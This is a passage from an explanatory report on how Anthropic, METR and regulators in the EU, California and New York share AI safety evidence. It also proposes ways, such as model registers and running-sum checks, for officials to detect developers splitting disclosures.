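| 24 July | Anthropic, system card | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Capability comparison | Not more capable overall |
| 14 August | Anthropic, risk report | Models up to 15 July | Twofold acceleration | Saturated tests, CoBench, staff use | "Low", less conviction |
| September | Anthropic, system card | Opus 5.5 | Sustained twofold acceleration | Speed-up of at least 1.5 | Not crossed |
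| By early November | Anthropic, system card | Haiku 5.5 | Pace of progress | Speed-up of about 1.7 | Estimate below twofold |
| Early November | Anthropic, share filing | Whole company | Dramatic acceleration | Company's own assessment | "May imminently meet" |
| 5 November | METR, review | Models up to 15 July | Early-warning threshold | Private risk report and internal data | Risk low, crossing plausible |
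| 5 November | METR, study | Models up to October | Pace before October 2025 | Index, interviews, internal data | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8), high uncertainty |

Anthropic never announced that it had crossed the threshold, although METR thinks it plausibly had by mid-July. Between late May and the August report, the company published three cards that mostly compared a new model with a stronger one. Released models gave outsiders little evidence. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Only the internal models made that argument hard to maintain.

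This fairly describes what readers could miss in the spring and early summer, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic then published Model 2's score, the growing share of work led by Claude, and speed-ups of 1.5 and 1.7. A company trying to hide the total would have had little reason to release any of these.

The doubling threshold is about the speed of progress. Unlike the threshold in the case of the six hacking models, it was not crossed through a series of small steps. If models came out at regular intervals and each were eight points better than the last, capabilities would grow at a constant pace. Readers would miss a crossing only if they missed a change in that pace, which they can do even if every report compares the new model with a fixed reference.

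### Did disclosure and outside review work?

Readers who followed all the documents could see the risk growing. Anthropic's rating rose from "very low" to "low", its confidence fell, and its estimates of the speed-up moved closer to a factor of two. Anthropic invited METR to do an outside review before its policy required one, and let METR publish findings that were uncomfortable for a company about to sell shares.

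The timing makes it harder to say that the system worked. METR gave its verdict on the July models 113 days after the coverage date, and by then Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4. If the threshold was meant to give the company time to prepare, an outside finding that it had plausibly been crossed nearly four months earlier was of limited use. Similarly, Anthropic already had Mythos Preview by the time METR gave its verdict on Opus 4.6 in May.

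Anthropic's reports disclosed a rising trend, but outsiders couldn't use them to tell when the company reached the point at which its own policy called for more protection. In February, the published evidence was too weak to support the rating. In September, the estimate had a lower limit but no upper one. In November, METR's most informative evidence was missing from the public version.

Anthropic has partly accepted this criticism. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

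That is a serious reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker one to withhold a model's overall score and the date it finished training, which reveal little about how the company built it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

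## Who receives the reports and what the law requires

When METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, it could read evidence that the public could not. Developers often give different readers different safety information, and laws in Europe and the United States now partly determine who receives what.

### What each reader needs and gets

Journalists and other members of the public need enough evidence to judge whether a developer's conclusions are believable. They get system cards, risk reports and whatever outsiders publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the rest is withheld because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Commercial information usually becomes less sensitive with time. A training detail probably loses most of its value to competitors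 after a few generations of models, whereas a method for making a virus more dangerous may have to stay secret for decades. Developers could therefore wait a year or two and then publish much of what they redacted for commercial reasons, which outsiders could use to check old conclusions.

Regulators have to decide whether a developer is following the rules and whether the public is at risk. They can receive secrets because the law requires them to keep such information confidential. But they mostly see what the rules require developers to send, and each rule covers only certain models, events or uses.

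Outside evaluators need raw results, models without safeguards, staff who will answer questions, and the right to publish. They used to get much less. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. For its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR (2025) received an unredacted internal review and sample data from alignment tests. Anthropic also completed a checklist of assumptions METR expected its assessment to depend on, but METR couldn't publish the answers. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, the redactions included details of a similar checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato listed the redactions in an online comment on METR's behalf and added that none had affected the conclusions.

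A report can also rely on undisclosed evidence without containing any redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR asked more than two dozen questions about it. Without a redaction to show that something is missing, readers may never suspect that the developer left evidence out of the text.

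A business that builds a product on someone else's model is a "downstream provider" in EU law. Under the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, it can ask the developer for documentation and should normally get it within 14 days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The standard form covers licensing, technical specifications, intended uses, integration, training, and energy and computing use. It has no category for dangerous-capability results, although a customer that connects a model to laboratory equipment would benefit from knowing what the model can do if its filters fail. The customer also knows things the developer may not, such as who uses the product and which tools the model can reach.

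The company's staff could in principle see everything, but no single employee does. Engineers know which filters are running, testers know what the model can do, and the people who write a risk report need information from both. When Anthropic published its February report, contractors had been using its models without biological filters for months, and the people who wrote it didn't know. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues warn in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that the information that could explain a serious incident is often dispersed, and some of it may be gone by the time the developer learns of the incident.

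In an invented example, four facts about one model reach different people:

| Fact | Who knows it | Why it seems harmless alone |
|---|---|---|
| Without filters, the model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure | The regulator and an outside evaluator | The developer has filters |
| The filters don't run on one of the routes to the model | A few engineers | They believe only vetted testers use that route |
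| A company sells anonymous access through that route | The company that sells it | It assumes the filters are on |
| The developer rates the remaining risk "very low" | Everyone | This is what people expect of a filtered model |

The first three facts together mean that an anonymous novice can get dangerous help. Nobody has lied, and each fact is known to someone, but no one knows all three. More test results wouldn't help the regulator here. The developer has the best chance of finding the problem, because it can question both its engineers and its customers.

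### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Their developers must test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Act is vague about how to do this, so the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Regulators presume that developers who follow the Code comply with the Act, although, according to the Code, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. When the Code came out, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic expressed support, and Meta said it would not sign.

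The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer that has signed must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before it puts a model on the EU market. The report has to include:

- how the model differs from the developer's other models on the market, and which versions of it exist
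- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, the elicitation methods, and comparisons between versions and with human scores where these apply
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully brought out
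- a general description of how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ

This is more than the public usually gets. For instance, none of the three system cards that McCaslin's group checked in 2025 included an example question. The list of conditions, which resembles the 13 claims in Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, helps the AI Office recognise when an old assessment is no longer valid.

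The developer must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The developer must then send an interim report without delay, containing its justification and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The AI Office may therefore not see the full test results until about three weeks after customers start using the model.

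Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A lapse like the one involving Anthropic's contractor can fall outside these deadlines. Anthropic found no clear misuse, so there was no known harm to trigger a deadline. A developer in that position might still have to update its Model Reports, because a filter that doesn't run can undermine the justification for accepting a model's risks. If the same setting affected several models, the AI Office could receive several updates, and it would see the full extent of the problem only if the developer explained the common cause.

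The Code also requires developers to decide whether "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, which means the combined risks from one model. Developers must consider all the versions of that model that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. They should also consider interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk. But the chapter doesn't require them to add up the risk from all their models.

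### What counts as one model

Whether the Code requires a developer to assess two products together depends on whether they are versions of the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this question. They aren't binding but will guide enforcement, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025).

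Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. The original developer's later work on the model, including fine-tuning, is part of the same lifecycle and never creates a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one base model in two configurations, so they would presumably count as one model.

This rule makes it harder for small updates to add up unnoticed. If a developer fine-tunes a model 20 times, it can't treat each version as a new model with a new starting point. It keeps one Model Report, which must contain a dated changelog of the report's own updates. If it pretrains a new model, it starts a new report, however similar the product is for customers. A developer that sells three versions of one pretrained model and one version of another needs two assessments of overall risk, but not one that covers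 all four products. It may write one Model Report for several models only if its assessment of one can't be understood without reference to the others.

Outsiders can't apply this rule by looking at product names, because two models with the same name may come from different pretraining runs, and one run may produce several differently named products. The developer has to describe a model's versions to the AI Office, but the public often has to guess which models share a run.

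Under the guidelines, another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If one company fine-tunes a model with 30% of the original computation and a second company then adds another 30%, neither passes the threshold, although together they have added 60%. The threshold is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission has some room to respond to such a case.

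According to Orrick, even a modifier above the threshold has provider duties only for the modification. The original developer and the modifier can therefore each describe their own work accurately without either having tested everything the finished product can do. A regulator would need to see both parties' documents and ask who had tested the combination.

### When the EU report needs an update

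After release, the developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come about.
- The model's abilities, behaviour or tools have changed materially, for instance through further training or more computation per answer.
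- People use the model differently, or have built it into different systems.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the developer must finish a new full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change in the EU. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time". The developer must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. It can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so an update can be much shorter than the original assessment.

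Developers must also update the report at least every six months for a model that is among their most capable on the market. There are three exceptions:

- The model's abilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

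When an earlier draft of the Code called for assessments every six months, industry objected that a fixed schedule isn't based on risk and would make safety engineers and researchers spend their time on redundant documents. It argued that companies should report after a major change in a model's risk profile. If nothing important has changed, a new report adds little, and the people who write it could have been testing something else.

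But a rule based only on major shifts can miss a risk that grows through many minor ones, whereas a fixed date makes the developer compare today's model with the last one it reported on. A major shift also triggers a report only if somebody notices it. A schedule doesn't guarantee that they will (Anthropic's February report missed the filter lapse), but it gives staff a regular reason to look.

The final Code also addresses much of the objection. It requires an assessment of a developer's whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if problems warrant it. The six-month rule applies only to the most capable models, and the first exception covers models that haven't changed.

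The six-monthly update rule may affect fast-moving developers less than either side assumed. Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026, so an update would have been due in late November. By September, both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had overtaken it. If a developer keeps replacing its best models every two months, few of them will still be among its most capable after six. The AI Office would still get information, because each replacement needs its own Model Report. But scheduled updates on existing models would rarely happen, even though customers may still be using those models.

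### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer can claim this status by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model". For each systemic risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
- Its scores on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
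- The developer knows of no other difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe there is one.

The reference model must have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. Models that were on the market before the Code came out don't have to meet this condition, so a developer could use one that has no Model Report. There must also be no reasonable grounds to consider the reference model's risks unacceptable. A competitor's hosted model will rarely qualify, because the developer would need its parameters and all the other information needed for a full assessment. A developer will therefore find it hard to get the exemption by arguing that a rival has already released an equally dangerous model.

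The developer of an exempt model must still write a Model Report and justify in it the claim that exempts the model. But the developer no longer has to arrange independent outside testing, give outside evaluators free access after release, update the report every six months or publish a summary. It can therefore avoid most outside scrutiny except the AI Office's.

The conditions are fairly strict if developers take them literally. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of Anthropic's weapons-related tests. If those tests counted as relevant benchmarks, Anthropic would have had to show that the gains were minor and didn't materially increase the risk. Saturated tests are a bigger problem because they can hide a new model's gains. The Code requires tests to be "state-of-the-art", which saturated tests arguably aren't, but the developer makes that judgement first.

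The Code also leaves some doubt about whether exemptions can form a chain. Suppose model B is slightly better than model A and qualifies as similarly safe, and a developer wants to use B as the reference for model C. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes parts of this assessment as "exempted" or "reduced" for models like B. On that reading, B can't be a reference, and every new model has to stay close to A. But the developer might argue that B did complete everything the Code required of it and has a Model Report. Minor gains from one model to the next could then add up. Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which favours the stricter reading. The AI Office could settle the question with a one-sentence clarification.

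If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped.

### What the EU public sees

Under the Code, the public gets summaries of Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summaries describe the results and safeguards at a high level. Developers may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to mark what they removed. CSET criticises this because it greatly reduces the public's ability to examine what developers do.

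Large developers often publish system cards with far more detail than the Code requires. The weak rule will matter more if one of them decides to publish less, because readers could lose the test results they use to connect one model with the next, and the developer might still be following the Code.

Developers must keep detailed records of their tests, safeguards and key decisions, but they only have to give them to the AI Office on request. For some of the records, they don't need to collect the information in one place until the office asks. This saves work, but officials have to know enough to ask, and the developer has to be able to find the information when they do.

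### Reporting duties in American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main risk-reporting duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Before or when these large developers deploy a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They can publish this in a system card.

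The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so a developer could decide that each of five updates is too small to count, without having to compare the fifth with the version it last reported on. It could also report on every update to be safe. An outsider who sees no report can't tell whether the developer judged the change minor or never considered it.

SB 53 also covers models that are never released. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer communicates to the office, and are exempt from the state's public records law. A system like Anthropic's Model 2 could therefore appear in a confidential summary in California without triggering a public report there. But developers only have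 to summarise their assessments, so one that assesses its internal models separately doesn't have to calculate their total risk.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

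Suppose a model carries out 2,000 unrelated cyberattacks that cause $1 million of damage each. The total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes close to the limit. If one group planned all the attacks as a campaign, a court might treat them as a single incident. There is a reasonable case for the single-incident test. It keeps the law focused on disasters, and a limit on total harm would be hard to apply because somebody would have to trace thousands of small losses to a model. A developer can still choose to consider widespread smaller harm.

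California requires more openness about redactions than the EU's Code does for public summaries. Developers may remove information from the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

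New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. As amended, it broadly follows California's approach, and large developers must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Illinois's SB 315 also contains reporting duties for AI developers.

The main duties in the EU, California and New York compare as follows:

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | Total across models required? |
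|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Model Report | New model on the EU market | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | No, only across versions of one model |
| EU Code, update | Justification for accepting the risk materially undermined | AI Office | Before release for a deliberate change, otherwise within a reasonable time | No |
| EU Code, periodic update | Model is among the developer's most capable on the market | AI Office | Every six months, with three exceptions | No |
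| EU Code, summary | Publication necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and model not exempt | Public | No fixed deadline | No |
| EU Code, incident report | Serious incident involving the model | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days | No |
| SB 53, transparency report | New or substantially modified frontier model | Public | Before or at deployment | No |
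| SB 53, internal-use summary | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| SB 53, incident report | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger to life | No |
| RAISE Act, incident report | Safety incident | New York State | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | No |

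A developer could meet every duty in this table without working out the combined risk from its models. The AI Office gets detailed reports on models on the EU market, while California gets summaries about models that developers use internally. If an internal model helps to build a public one, each authority may have only part of the explanation for a sudden change in risk. Developers must tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop other models, but only in a report on a model they are placing on the EU market. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires the two authorities to compare what they know.

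### Anthropic's two frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. The compliance framework sorted models' capabilities into tiers and covered cyberattacks, sabotage by AI models, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

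Anthropic dropped hacking and radiological and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy in February 2026, but its compliance framework still covered them. Readers of the voluntary policy alone could easily have concluded that Anthropic had stopped assessing these risks. The compliance framework, in turn, doesn't include the voluntary policy's threshold for automated research.

A company has good reason to have two frameworks. If missing its own target can break the law, its lawyers will want modest targets. In a voluntary policy, it can aim higher, admit that it might fail and change its plans as the evidence changes. Anthropic's regular company-wide risk reports come from its voluntary policy, not from SB 53.

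A promise in Anthropic's voluntary policy is harder to enforce than one in its compliance framework, because the legal duty to follow a published framework applies to the compliance framework. If Anthropic moved a safeguard from the compliance framework to the voluntary policy, the safeguard could lose most of its legal force even if staff did nothing differently. The company would still have to avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

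A model can also receive different verdicts under two frameworks. It might reach a high tier for hacking under the compliance framework while the company-wide report, which has no section on hacking, rates the four threats it covers as "low". Both verdicts could be correct. Anthropic could prevent confusion by publishing a one-page table that lists each risk, the framework that covers it, the latest verdict under each, and the document with the evidence. OpenAI could do the same for its Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework.

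### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly defined investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
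| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. METR will also describe the scope and limits of its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

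Evaluators still don't get access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, though it will generally try to share such details when they really matter to an assessment. The other limits can matter too. In the invented example, the decisive fact was that a company sold anonymous access to the model, and an evaluator who can't see customer data might not find that out unless an employee mentioned it.

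SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report and will need approval to publish. Some biological details would be dangerous to publish, but Anthropic could redact them and still let SecureBio publish its overall conclusion. Under the current terms, if no review appears, the public can't tell whether SecureBio is still working, found nothing new or didn't get permission. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after this review.

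The terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

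The most direct criticism is that the team is too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Krell replies that those banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable.

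This problem is worse when the evidence of a danger is spread across several documents. Suppose the team can read a random tenth of the relevant documents and must read three particular ones to recognize a danger. It has about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of reading at least one of the three, but only a 0.1% chance (0.1³) of reading them all. A small team may therefore find many odd facts and still miss the connection between them.

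Evaluators can follow up an odd fact instead of reading at random, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The evaluators might learn more from one conversation with the right engineer than from a thousand documents. Other security experts quoted by Global Security Mag welcomed the arrangement, and Krell would rather have it than not. But he is right that six people can't check everything, and METR could help readers by listing which teams, systems and risks it did not examine.

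Independence is another concern, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. METR accepts no payment for this work, but according to its *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to criticise that company, even with a contractual right to publish.

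METR also keeps the six staff separate from the rest of the organisation. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what this team sees. This protects Anthropic's secrets and makes it easier for competitors to trust METR with theirs, but it also limits what METR can work out about the industry. If METR placed a similar team at OpenAI under the same rules, it would have access to both companies' evidence, but nobody there could combine it.

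Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and the US government's account of the accord. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. By that wording alone, a company could keep the pledge by hiring an evaluator for one narrow investigation and reserving the right to approve what the evaluator publishes.

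## How a regulator can detect split disclosure

The EU's AI Office can order companies to hand over documents, and California's Attorney General can to some extent. A small team of evaluators inside one company can follow up an odd fact but doesn't have this power. To use it well, officials need to know which reports and results should exist, or they won't notice when one is missing.

### A register of models

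Officials could keep a register for each developer and fill it in like this:

1. List every model in use, including internal ones, and every checkpoint that staff or customers work with. Training can produce thousands of checkpoints, so the list leaves out those that nobody uses.
2. Link each entry to the report that covers it and to its reference model. Follow the references back to the last model that went through a full assessment.
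3. Enter the scores on anchor tests, with the elicitation and safeguards used.
4. Write down every carry-over claim, and every result that appeared in the previous report but not in this one.
5. Compare what the developer has told the public, regulators and investors.
6. Ask for whatever is missing, set a deadline and record the answer.

Part of the register for an invented developer might look like this:

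| Model | Use | Report | Reference model | Anchor test | Evidence on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public since January | System card | – | 31% | Full tests |
| A, updated | Public since March | Addendum | A | 37% | Carried over from A |
| B | Public since May | System card | A, updated | 44% | Carried over from updated A |
| C | Internal since June | None | None | None | None |

B's system card truthfully reports a gain of seven points. But the register shows that B is 13 points above A, the last model with full tests, and that the claim about B's risk depends on two carry-overs in a row. The row for C is nearly empty. All of this may be legal, but officials now know to ask about it.

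Investor documents are worth including because companies can be sued for misleading shareholders about a risk, which gives them a reason to be blunt. For example, Anthropic's clearest warning about automated research was in its share filing. If a risk appears in an investor document but not in a confidential report to a regulator, the regulator should ask why.

The hardest part is finding models that the developer hasn't listed. Officials can estimate how many are missing by compiling a second list from price lists, incident reports and staff tips. Ecologists use the same method to count fish:

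N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of models on both, and N is the estimated total. If the developer lists 40 models and officials independently find ten, eight of which are on the developer's list, N is 40 × 10 / 8, or 50. With only ten models on the second list, this estimate is very rough, and the true total could be from 42 to about 90. The estimate will also tend to be too low, because internal models are harder to find from outside.

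### Warning signs and innocent explanations

Some patterns in the register deserve a closer look, although each can have an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The developer drops a test after a high score | The test was saturated, or its questions had leaked | The new model's score on the old test |
| The reference model changes | The developer retired the old one, or a newer one makes a fairer comparison | Scores for both reference models on every measure |
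| Several updates fall just below a trigger | Teams plan updates that don't need a month of testing | The total change since the last full assessment |
| The developer rewords a threshold shortly before a release | Staff found the old wording unclear when they tried to apply it | Verdicts under both wordings, and drafts from before the test results |

Officials can check whether the third pattern is likely to be due to chance. Suppose the trigger is a gain of ten points, and five of six updates gained between eight and ten. If gains were spread evenly between zero and ten, at least five of the six would fall in that range only about 0.2% of the time. So the trigger probably affected how the developer planned its updates. The developer may have only wanted to avoid a month of tests, rather than to hide the total. Officials can ask for a full assessment without settling the motive, because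 the total may be just as large either way.

For the fourth, the EU's Code of Practice already provides some of the evidence. The Code's safety rules, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, require a developer that updates its framework to include a dated changelog explaining how and why. The developer must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. If the developer forecast that a model would reach the next tier in the spring, and then reworded that tier in March, officials have a good reason to ask for the drafts.

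A single warning sign is weak evidence of intent if deliberate splitting is rare. Suppose it occurs in 2% of report series, and that a given sign appears in 80% of those and in 20% of the others. When officials see the sign, the chance of deliberate splitting is

0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2)

or about 8%. A second, independent sign raises it to about 25%. But the signs often aren't independent. A developer that moves to a new generation of models may replace its tests, its reference model and its threshold all at once, for good reasons.

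### A running total of small gains

To catch a series of small gains, officials can borrow the cumulative-sum check, which factories use to notice when a machine slowly drifts out of adjustment:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + d_t − k)

S_t is the running total after step t, and it starts at zero. d_t is the gain over the previous model, and k is the gain per release that the regulator will tolerate. A common choice for k is half the gain the regulator wants to catch. Because the total can't fall below zero, one disappointing model doesn't cancel out later gains.

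In the example of the six hacking models, every step was 8 points. With k = 4 and an alarm for any total above 12, the check goes like this:

| Step | Running total | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 to 2 | 0 + 8 − 4 = 4 | No |
| Model 2 to 3 | 4 + 8 − 4 = 8 | No |
| Model 3 to 4 | 8 + 8 − 4 = 12 | No |
| Model 4 to 5 | 12 + 8 − 4 = 16 | Yes |

The alarm sounds at the fourth step, although each gain was below the developer's 10-point limit. A regulator with all the scores could also compare model 5 with model 1 directly. The running total is more useful when the developer publishes only the gain over the previous model, or when the regulator accepts some growth with every release.

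With 100 tasks per model, however, the standard error of each gain is about six points. Suppose the models really improve by only four points per release, which the regulator tolerates, and evaluators retest both models for every comparison, so the errors are independent. The alarm would still sound about once every ten releases. Once chance has raised the total to 8, any measured gain above 8 points triggers the alarm, and a gain that large occurs a quarter of the time. Even if the models didn't improve at all, there would be a false alarm about every 70 releases.

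Raising the alarm level to 24 would cut false alarms at the tolerated pace to about one in 27 releases. But with steps of 8 points, the alarm would not sound until the seventh step. Using more tasks per test would reduce the errors without this delay.

Small models can also cause false alarms. If a developer releases a small model that scores 20 points below its previous best, and then another model that matches that best, the check registers a gain of 20 points. Officials should therefore run the check separately for each product line, or on the developer's best score to date. An alarm is a reason for officials to ask for the full set of scores, but it isn't proof of split disclosure by itself.

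### How other fields deal with splitting

Several other fields have rules to stop people from avoiding scrutiny by dividing something large into small parts:

| Field | Rule | Test | Does anyone have to show intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment, EU | National size limits must not let developers escape assessment by splitting projects | Are the projects together likely to have significant effects? | No |
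| Environmental review, US | Agencies must not review connected projects separately | Are the parts linked in function and timing, and would each be worth building alone? | No |
| Accounting, US | Companies must judge misstatements both separately and together | Would a reasonable investor consider them important? | Not to require a correction, but yes for fraud |
| Banking, US: reports | Banks must add up one person's cash deposits on the same day | Is the total over $10,000? | No |
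| Banking, US: structuring | Nobody may split transactions to avoid a report | Was that the purpose? | Yes |

The EU rule comes from case C-392/96, in which the Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in 1999. Ireland had exempted several kinds of project, including peat extraction, from assessment if they were below a certain size. The Court objected that a series of small projects could then escape assessment even if together they were likely to have significant effects. It ruled against the size limits without needing to find that any developer had split a project on purpose.

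In 2014 a US appeals court applied the American rule to the federal energy regulator, which had separately reviewed four upgrades to one gas pipeline. The court found the upgrades so closely connected that the regulator should have considered them together. The protection has since weakened. In 2025 the White House withdrew general regulations that had included a ban on splitting projects to avoid review, and the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about how far a review must reach.

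A regulator could count several AI updates as one change if they share a pretraining run, a set of safeguards and the same customers. These links are a better guide than whether each update would be worth building alone, because almost any software update is useful by itself.

The accounting rule comes from Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, which the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued in 1999. A company can't dismiss a misstatement just because it is below some percentage, such as 5% of profit. It also has to ask whether the misstatement hides a change in a trend or turns a loss into a profit. The staff treat intent as evidence that a small error mattered to management, though intent doesn't itself make the error important.

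A later bulletin, from 2006, is even closer to the AI problem. It requires a company to consider both the error in each year's profit and the error accumulated on its balance sheet. If a company overstates a debt by another $20 million each year for five years, each year's error in profit may be small, but the balance sheet ends up wrong by $100 million. An AI developer could similarly report both the gain over the previous model and the gain over the last model it fully assessed.

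US securities law also prohibits half-truths, true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. But in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that silence alone doesn't violate the main rule against misleading statements. By analogy, a system card that misleads by omission would be easier to challenge than a missing one.

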